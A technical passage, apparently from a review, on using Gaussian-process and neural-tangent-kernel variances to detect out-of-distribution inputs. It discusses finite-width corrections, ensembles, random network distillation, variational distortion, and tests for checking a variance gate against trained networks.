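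One can also keep a finite network's activation and change the prior over its weights so that the network imitates a chosen GP. The ridgelet prior does this, but only on a region that the user specifies in advance. D'Angelo and Henning compare that requirement to training on OOD data, because the user has to know where the unfamiliar inputs will lie. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, point out two further drawbacks of the ridgelet prior. Its computation grows with the cube of the layer width, and in $d$ dimensions, halving its error bound takes $2^d$ times as many integration points.

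Alberts and Bilionis propose a prior that gives each weight setting a probability according to how plausible the resulting function is under the chosen GP. The computation grows only linearly with the number of weights. Their examples are scientific regression, time series and physical inverse problems, not image screening. The plausibility is an integral over a chosen domain, so this prior does not control the network outside that domain either.

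A GP can also be added to an existing classifier. Chen, Sung and Kusari (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, fit one to the scores a network produces before the softmax and set the detection boundary using only in-distribution data. They report better detection than the leading methods when no OOD examples are available for training. The scores come from the same features as the predictions, so dogs whose features resemble those of cats would remain hard to detect. Zakirov and Tkačik (2025), in *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, put an RBF kernel on learned image features and predicted the responses of retinal cells with a better likelihood than a plain RBF kernel. The result is encouraging for such combinations, but the study did not test OOD detection.

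### An extension with infinitely many kinks

Kristiadi and colleagues attack the overconfidence far from the data directly. Their remedy adds ReLU units whose kinks, the points where a unit switches on, lie at regular intervals all the way to infinity. In one dimension, put a unit $\max(0,x-c)$ at every $c>0$ and give the output weights a total variance of $\sigma^2$ per unit of length. The variance at $x>0$ is then

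$$\sigma^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\sigma^2x^3}{3}.$$

The variance grows cubically because an input with a larger norm activates more units and increases each one's output. Mirror-image units cover negative values, and the kernel averages over the coordinates for multidimensional inputs.

An infinitely wide ReLU network also has infinitely many units, but its variance grows only quadratically because of where the kinks lie. When the weights and biases are Gaussian with fixed variance, nearly all the kinks are within a limited distance of the origin, so moving an input beyond that distance crosses almost no new ones.

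When the variance grows cubically and the mean grows linearly, the confidence falls to one half for two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that it tends to $1/C$ for $C$ classes. How quickly it falls depends on $\sigma^2$. The table uses the earlier example with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, and adds a cubic term that contributes a variance of only 0.01 at the original input.

| Scale factor $\alpha$ | Confidence without the extension | Confidence with it |
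|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

At ten times the original length, the model is still more confident than at the original input. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned $\sigma^2$ on validation data, and in their experiments the confidence reached its limit at fairly small scale factors. For images, the input length is bounded, because a vector of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 has length at most 28.

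The more useful version for images also adds such units to the network's hidden layers, where a foreign image may be far from the data even if it is close in pixel space. The table shows the percentage of foreign images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ones, averaged over five foreign datasets for each training set. The base model is a last-layer Laplace approximation.

| Training data | Trained network | Ensemble | Laplace | Laplace with extension | Same, tuned with noise images |
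|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 24.2 |
| SVHN | 17.8 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 63.0 |

The gain is large on MNIST and small elsewhere, and on CIFAR-100 most out-of-distribution (OOD) images still go undetected. The theorem does not guarantee detection in these tests because it covers only inputs infinitely far from the training data. The extension does not change the predicted mean and adds little computation to each prediction. Tuning it with noise images as stand-ins for OOD data improves detection but slightly worsens calibration on ordinary data, because a single scale per layer cannot give OOD inputs high variance while keeping it low for nearby ordinary inputs.

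Someone with an exact GP can add the cubic kernel to the ReLU kernel directly, since the sum of two kernels is a kernel. They should first centre and scale the inputs so that the data lie near the origin, where the added variance is small.

### Checks before relying on the gate

A good first test is to multiply a few training inputs by 0.1, 10 and 100 and run them through the whole system, including any preprocessing. Without a bias, the variance should change by factors of 0.01, 100 and 10,000. If it does not change, the preprocessing rescales inputs, and only a separate limit on input length can catch the altered ones. The same limit is needed if the variance at the enlarged inputs falls below the rejection threshold. An all-black image, a constant grey image and the negative of a training image also belong in this test.

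The next test is to search for inputs with low variance and look at them. D'Angelo and Henning suggest drawing inputs with a probability that falls exponentially with their predictive standard deviation. A simpler method starts from random noise or a foreign image and changes the pixels step by step to reduce the variance, keeping the input vector's length fixed so that the search does not end at a black image. If the results look nothing like the training data, each one is an example of an out-of-distribution input that the gate misses. This search can find failures that foreign datasets do not contain, but if it finds none, there may still be failures among inputs it did not visit.

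Finally, an evaluation should test several kinds of shift and report them separately. For a digit classifier, these could include digits left out of training, letters, clothing, and rotated or blurred versions of familiar digits. Averaging them would hide the difference between 0.995 on clothing and 0.884 on unfamiliar digits. New classes and altered images call for different standards. The classifier can never label a letter correctly, so every accepted letter is an error, but it should accept a blurred digit that it still reads correctly. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be uncertain on foreign examples lowered accuracy on such altered images by more than 10%. For these images, the evaluation should focus on the error rate among accepted inputs.

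A useful check is to rank the same inputs by length alone and by distance to the nearest training input. If either score separates the groups as well as the predictive variance does, the GP adds nothing to detecting that kind of shift, and the simpler score needs far less computation.

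## Checking that the result holds for a finite trained network

The NNGP variance is exact for Bayesian inference with infinitely wide layers. Networks used in practice have layers of finite width, adapt their features to the labels, and are usually trained by gradient descent. Each of these differences can change the size of the variance or how inputs rank by variance.

### Finite width

Long sampling runs of finite Bayesian networks have mostly agreed with the GP. Matthews and colleagues found this with only 50 units per layer, and D'Angelo and Henning found it in their two-cluster experiment. But these datasets were small, and a finite network's deviation from the GP can grow with both depth and the number of training examples.

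The effect of depth is already present in untrained networks. In a ReLU network without biases, the signal size after a layer is proportional to the average squared output of its $N$ units. The square of a ReLU applied to a standard Gaussian variable has mean 1/2 and variance 5/4, so this average has a relative variance of $5/N$. The random factors from successive layers multiply, so the logarithm of the signal size after $L$ layers has a variance of about $5L/N$. With 500 units per layer, the output variance typically differs between draws of the hidden weights by about 10% for one layer and 30% for ten layers.

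After training, the deviation also depends on the number of examples $n$. Hanin and Jiang credit Hanin and Zlokapa with deriving the exact posterior of deep linear networks, which have no activation function, and identifying $nL/N$ as the effective depth. The reason is that a deep linear network with one output is a draw from a GP multiplied by $\sqrt s$, where $s$ is a random scale. For wide layers, $\log s$ has a variance of about $2L/N$. Given noise-free targets $t$, the log-likelihood of $s$ is, up to a constant,

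$$-\frac n2\log s-\frac{n\lambda}{2s},\qquad \lambda=\frac{t^\top K^{-1}t}{n}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which marginal likelihood would rescale the kernel. At $s=1$, the slope with respect to $\log s$ is $n(\lambda-1)/2$. Multiplying this slope by the prior variance of $\log s$ gives the shift in $\log s$ when the shift is small. The predictive variance of the finite network is then

$$v_N(x_*)\approx v(x_*)\left[1+(\lambda-1)\frac{nL}{N}\right].$$

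The mean does not change, because the scale cancels without noise.

For example, with five layers of 5,000 units, 100 training examples and $\lambda=3$, $nL/N$ is 0.1 and the finite network's variance is about 20% higher than the GP's. Comparing untrained networks with the GP prior would hardly reveal this difference, because the standard deviation of $\log s$ is only about 0.04.

Hanin and Jiang obtain the same first-order correction for shaped activations, which are nearly linear. They assume fewer examples than input dimensions and let depth and width grow before the number of examples. They do not prove that taking these limits in another order gives the same result. The formula also requires $nL/N$ to be small. This ratio was 6 for the datasets with 100 training points in the study by Matthews and colleagues, and it is 50 for 50,000 MNIST images and one layer of 1,000 units. The error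 can still be small when the ratio is high, because the correction vanishes when $\lambda=1$.

The correction factor is the same at every test input, so in this approximation finite width does not change the ranking of inputs and matters only to a gate with a fixed threshold. There is no such guarantee for ordinary ReLU networks with a large $nL/N$.

### Feature learning

A fixed kernel cannot adapt to the labels. Suppose only the upper half of an image determines its class. The NNGP kernel treats all pixels alike, so an unusual lower half can raise the variance as much as an unusual upper half. A finite network can learn to ignore the lower half, and the NNGP variance would then be high for some images on which the network's prediction is reliable.

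Hanin and Jiang describe their corrected posterior as a kernel method whose features depend on the training data. To first order, this dependence is mild, since the labels affect the variance only through the common factor $\lambda$. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, find a stronger effect using large-deviation theory, which studies events whose probability falls exponentially as a system grows. A random network of width $N$ has a last-hidden-layer kernel close to $\kappa$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-N I(\kappa)}$. The cost $I(\kappa)$ is zero at the NNGP kernel and positive elsewhere. With a noise variance of 1, the posterior concentrates on the kernel that minimises

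$$I(\kappa)+\tfrac12\,t^\top(\kappa+I)^{-1}t,$$

where $\kappa$ in the second term is the kernel matrix of the training inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term is smaller for kernels under which the labels are less surprising. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the best kernel differs from the NNGP kernel unless all the targets are zero.

This result holds at infinite width but does not contradict the convergence to the NNGP posterior, because it assumes a log-likelihood multiplied by the width $N$. This is equivalent to keeping the noise variance at 1 and multiplying the targets by $\sqrt N$. The targets then become less likely under the prior as the network widens, which keeps their effect on the kernel from vanishing. With fixed targets and fixed noise, that effect disappears as the width grows.

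In one experiment, Papagiannouli and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units on six points of a step function. At a test input outside the training range, the posterior samples had a standard deviation of 0.187 with the reweighted likelihood and 1.977 with the ordinary one. The two figures are on different scales, because the first is for the output divided by $\sqrt{128}$. Dividing the second by $\sqrt{128}$ gives 0.175, so the reweighted posterior is about 7% wider on the same scale.

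The theory also predicts that a random finite network produces extreme outputs more often than a Gaussian distribution implies. In simulations of ten million networks at each of four widths, from 32 to 256 units, the tails of the output distribution approached the predicted ones as the width grew. A rule such as "within three standard deviations" is therefore less safe for a finite network than for the GP.

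### The variance of a trained ensemble

The variance of an ensemble trained from different random starts has an exact formula in the infinite-width limit. Let $w=\Theta^{-1}\Theta_*$ be the weights that NTK regression gives to the training targets. The earlier formula for a fully trained network then becomes

$$f_\infty(x_*) = w^\top t + f_0(x_*) - w^\top f_0(X).$$

Only the starting function $f_0$ is random, and its covariance is the NNGP kernel $k$. The ensemble variance is therefore

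$$v_{\text{ens}}(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - 2w^\top k_* + w^\top K w.$$

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this formula from earlier work by Lee and colleagues in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. They note that it is not a Bayesian posterior variance, because it mixes two kernels. Like the NNGP variance, it does not depend on the labels.

The formula has the same form as the expected squared error under a wrong prior. It gives the error of NTK regression when the true function comes from the NNGP prior. The NNGP weights $K^{-1}k_*$ minimise that error, so the ensemble variance is never below the noise-free NNGP variance $v$. There is also an upper limit. The NTK is the sum of the NNGP kernel, which comes from the last layer's parameters, and a second kernel from the earlier layers. Adding the second kernel to the prior of the true function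 can only increase the expected error. Hence

$$v(x_*)\le v_{\text{ens}}(x_*)\le v_\Theta(x_*),$$

where $v_\Theta$ is the posterior variance of a GP with the NTK as its prior kernel.

Computing these variances requires one addition to the layer recursion. Start with $\Theta^0=k^0$, and at each hidden layer set

$$\Theta^l = k^l+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}\,\Theta^{l-1},$$

where $\theta$ is the same angle as in the recursion for $k^l$. The table uses the quarter-circle example with four noise-free training inputs and one hidden layer.

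| Variance | In the plane | Out of the plane | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior, $v$ | 0.0022 | 0.219 | 101 |
| Trained ensemble, $v_{\text{ens}}$ | 0.0026 | 0.221 | 85 |
| NTK posterior, $v_\Theta$ | 0.091 | 0.681 | 7.5 |

The ensemble variance is close to the NNGP variance here, 19% higher in the plane and 1% higher outside it. The NTK posterior variance is about 42 times the NNGP variance in the plane. When the angle between two inputs is small, the NTK falls linearly with the angle and the NNGP kernel falls quadratically. Functions drawn from the NTK prior are therefore rougher, so nearby observations leave more uncertainty. The NTK governs training, but using it as a GP prior gives a poor estimate of the ensemble's spread.

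### Training methods with a Bayesian interpretation

If gradient descent changes only the last layer, the NTK reduces to the NNGP kernel. The ensemble variance then equals the noise-free NNGP variance in the infinite-width limit. An ensemble trained this way is a useful control, since any difference between the two variances comes from the finite width, unfinished training or the small number of networks.

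Noisy labels require a change to the training loss. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, add a penalty of $\beta/2$ times the squared distance between the weights and their starting values. They prove that a sufficiently wide network still trains like a linear model, which earlier work had assumed. Its prediction becomes

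$$f_0(x_*)+\Theta_*^\top(\Theta+\beta I)^{-1}(t-f_0(X)),$$

the posterior mean of a GP with noise variance $\beta$ and prior mean $f_0$. The variance across random starts is still not a posterior variance. One missing part is the label noise, which one can include by adding independent noise of variance $\beta$ to the targets of each network. Together with training only the last layer, this gives the NNGP variance with noise.

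Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also propose a shifted network, which replaces the random starting function with a prior mean chosen by the user. A single training run then approximates the posterior mean. At infinite width every random start leads to the same prediction, so the spread of an ensemble of shifted networks shrinks to zero as the layers widen and does not measure uncertainty.

Random network distillation (RND) avoids training an ensemble. It trains a predictor network to copy the outputs of a target network that keeps its random starting weights. The predictor is trained only on the training inputs, so its error is small there and larger elsewhere. Zanger and colleagues prove that, at infinite width, half the expected squared error equals the ensemble variance. Their formula for several outputs includes the factor of one half, which their single-output formula omits. An RND model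 with $m$ outputs gives as precise an estimate as an ensemble of $m+1$ networks, because at infinite width the outputs are independent even though they share hidden layers.

To give RND a Bayesian interpretation, Zanger et al. change the target so that the predictor's initial error has the NTK as its covariance. Their target is a randomly weighted sum of the gradients of the predictor's output with respect to the parameters of its earlier layers. He et al. (2020) had used the same idea for ensembles. After training, the error is a sample from the NTK posterior, centred on zero. This posterior corresponds to the last row of the table above, so the modification can greatly reduce the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

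Zanger and colleagues ran experiments with ten training points in three dimensions and up to 512 networks. The difference between RND errors and ensemble variances shrank as the networks widened. How the two compare in finite networks that learn features remains an open question.

### How variational approximations distort the variance

Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent, which can remove the differences in predictive variance that a variance gate relies on. Suppose a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has a prior variance of 1 for each weight and one observation at $(1,1)$ with noise variance 0.1. The exact posterior variance is 0.095 at $(1,1)$ and 2 at $(1,-1)$, a direction the data do not cover. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/11, so the predictive variance is 0.18 at both inputs. This is nearly twice the exact value at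 $(1,1)$ and one eleventh of the exact value at $(1,-1)$.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, report that Odgers and colleagues proved this pattern for Bayesian linear regression. Coker and colleagues showed that in wide networks the approximation can also fail to capture the mean. Zhang and Randrianarisoa explain why this happens in a linear network with one hidden layer. Moving the predicted mean away from zero incurs a penalty for departing from the prior, which grows like $\sqrt N$, while the possible improvement in fit does not grow with $N$. Beyond a certain width, the best approximation therefore predicts a mean of exactly zero everywhere.

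A common remedy is to multiply the penalty by a temperature $T$ below 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa let $T=\tau/N^c$ and calculated the infinite-width limit for every positive $\tau$ and $c$. The table shows the limits at one test input for their simulated dataset of 40 examples. In the rows for $c=1/2$ and $c=1$, they chose $\tau$ to match the exact mean or variance.

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
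| Exact NNGP posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, $c<1/2$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, $c=1/2$ | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, $1/2<c<1$ | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, $c=1$ | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, $c>1$ | 2.05 | 0 |

No choice of $\tau$ and $c$ recovers both the mean and the variance. By the time the variance starts to change, the mean has already reached the least-squares prediction, which ignores the prior. Results at practical widths can also be misleading. With $c=0.95$, the variance fell to 0.29 at about 1,000 units, close to the exact 0.25, then rose toward 0.50, reaching 0.36 at 268 million units.

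Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove these limits only for linear networks and for the best possible approximation, which gradient descent may not find. Still, if a variational network's variance differs from the NNGP variance, the approximation is a likely cause. One sign of this is that the variances all approach their prior values as the network widens.

### Using the trained network's own kernel

Another approach computes the empirical NTK, $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$, at the network's final weights, so the kernel reflects the features the network has learned. Inserting this kernel into the GP variance formula gives an uncertainty for the trained network without assuming infinite width. The kernel depends on the labels through the trained weights.

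Wilson and colleagues retrain a linear approximation of the network from weights randomly perturbed with standard deviation $\gamma$, which shows what this variance measures. For squared error, retraining removes the part of each perturbation that changes the training predictions and leaves the rest. The resulting variance at a test input is $\gamma^2$ times the squared distance between the network's gradient there and the span of the training gradients. The value of $\gamma$ therefore scales all the variances, and choosing it requires held-out data. Miñoza and colleagues, who used only the last layer's part of this kernel for weather forecasts, also had to fit the scale on held-out data.

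Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, applied the full kernel to atomic simulation. Their networks predict the energy of a configuration of atoms, and the forces follow from the energy's slope. They used the gradient of the predicted energy with respect to all the weights as the feature vector $\phi$, and defined the uncertainty as

$$U(x)=\lambda_r\,\phi(x)^\top(F+\lambda_r I)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

The matrix $F$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the training configurations, and $\lambda_r$ acts as the noise variance. $U(x)$ equals the GP variance with the empirical NTK. To save computation, they randomly project the gradients onto fewer dimensions. Their theorem bounds the resulting error by a small multiple of $\lambda_r+U(x)$, so the projection can badly distort variances far below $\lambda_r$.

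On held-out simulations of small molecules, the uncertainty had a mean rank correlation of 0.68 with the force errors, the highest among the methods compared. It was about as good as a three-network ensemble for deciding which predictions to keep. The ensemble is a noisy benchmark because the sample variance of three Gaussian values has a standard deviation as large as its mean, although averaging over many force components reduces the noise.

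Ananth and Yue also used the uncertainty to choose new configurations for computationally demanding quantum calculations. The variance does not depend on the labels, so they could update it after each choice without waiting for the result or retraining the network. These updates avoid choosing many nearly identical configurations. The method produced the lowest force errors on both datasets tested, and each cycle on the chemical reaction dataset was 2.6 times faster than with the ensemble. The update keeps the features fixed, so the kernel needs recomputing after the network trains on the new data.

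Empirical NTK methods describe functions close to one trained solution. Separate training runs can produce networks with quite different features, and only an ensemble includes that variation.

### Evidence against the kernel picture

In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether wide trained networks make similar predictions to NTK regression. They drew 1,000 noise-free values from a GP with the NTK as its kernel, trained on two thirds of them, and repeated this 50 times. The networks had 10,000 units per hidden layer.

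| Method | Error, one hidden layer | Error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK regression | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NNGP regression | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The network's root-mean-square error is about three times the kernel's. Adding a layer lowers the network's error by 7% but hardly changes the kernel's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

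Random initialization cannot explain the gap. The average NTK posterior variance is about $0.063^2=0.004$, because the data come from that prior. The ensemble variance is no larger, so even with random initialization, a fully trained infinitely wide network would have an error of at most about 0.09. Unfinished training is a more likely cause, since gradient descent is slowest to fit the directions in which the kernel matrix has small eigenvalues. A training error well above zero would support this explanation. The comparison between depths is weak evidence, because the two-layer network trained for 6,000 passes through the data and the one-layer network for 3,000.

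Even if unfinished training is the cause, the result matters because practical networks rarely train to convergence, so the formula for $v_{\text{ens}}$ may describe them poorly. The experiment did not measure variances, and they can't be reliably inferred from accuracy. The two kernels had almost identical errors in this experiment, but their variances differed by a factor of about 42 in the quarter-circle example.

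Liu and colleagues also cite experiments by Chizat and colleagues in which practical convolutional networks performed worse as their training became closer to training with a fixed kernel. If widening a network brings it closer to the GP but makes it less accurate, the GP describes a different and less useful model.

### A test for a particular network

Testing the NNGP variance against a real network takes a few dozen training runs. Using a few thousand training examples keeps these runs practical, but the final comparisons should use as much of the full dataset as possible, because the network's deviation from the NNGP variance can grow with the training set size $n$.

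1. Choose three widths, for example 128, 512 and 2,048 units, and train 20 networks at each width from different random starts. Put the factor $\sigma_w/\sqrt N$ in the network's equations, as the NTK formulas assume, and record the final training error.
2. Choose at least 1,000 test inputs, including ordinary inputs, altered copies and plainly foreign ones. Compute the ensemble's sample variance at each, along with $v$ and $v_{\text{ens}}$.
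3. Compute the rank correlation between the ensemble variance and each GP variance, separately for every kind of input. A correlation over the whole mixture can be high merely because foreign inputs differ from ordinary ones.
4. Compare the inputs that each variance would reject at the chosen false-alarm rate. Two variances can agree on most inputs and still reject different ones.
5. Repeat the comparison at several depths and training set sizes.

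The sample variance of $M$ networks has a relative standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 71% for five networks, 32% for 20 and 14% for 100. This noise lowers the rank correlation even if the formula is perfect. Splitting the ensemble in half and correlating the two sets of variances shows roughly how much the noise lowers it. If the halves correlate at 0.8, the variance from the full ensemble should correlate at about 0.94 with a perfect formula, so a correlation of only 0.8 with the GP would suggest real disagreement.

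The results at different widths help identify the cause of a disagreement. If the correlation rises towards 1 as the network widens, finite width is the cause, and the widest network that can be trained may be close enough to the GP. If only the overall size of the variance differs, rescaling it on held-out data is enough. If the correlation stays low at every width, the control ensemble, with only the last layer trained, can be used to check the kernel code. If that ensemble agrees with $v$ but the fully trained ensemble disagrees with $v_{\text{ens}}$, the likely causes are unfinished training and feature learning.

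Training a second ensemble on the same inputs with shuffled labels tests directly for feature learning. At infinite width and after full training, neither $v$ nor $v_{\text{ens}}$ would change. A change in the ranking of the variances shows that the finite network's uncertainty depends on the labels, provided that both ensembles reach the same low training error. Random labels take longer to fit, so stopping both ensembles after the same number of steps would mix the effect of the labels with that of incomplete training.

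Extra ReLU layers reduce the contrast in the GP's predictive variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the ratio of variance on unfamiliar inputs to variance on familiar ones falls from 6 with one layer to 2 with ten, for example, the ensembles should show a similar fall. At fixed width, however, a deeper network is also further from its infinite-width limit. Repeating the test with the width $N$ increased in proportion to the depth $L$ keeps $L/N$ constant and separates the effect of depth from that of finite width.

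The GP's contrast usually grows with more examples from the same source. To check whether a finite network's contrast does too, one can train ensembles on a quarter, a half and all of the data, and compare their contrast with the GP's. Doubling $n$ at fixed width also doubles $nL/N$, so the experiment also needs a version in which the width grows with the dataset. If the contrast grows only in this second version, collecting more data will not improve a gate for the network at its present width.

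The final check compares every available variance with the errors of the one network in use, on both ordinary and shifted data. The NNGP variance may rank that network's errors well even if it differs from the ensemble's spread, and the members of an ensemble that matches the formula may still agree on a wrong answer. If the variance from the empirical NTK or a small ensemble ranks the errors clearly better than the NNGP variance does, it is the better choice for the gate, whatever the infinite-width theory predicts.
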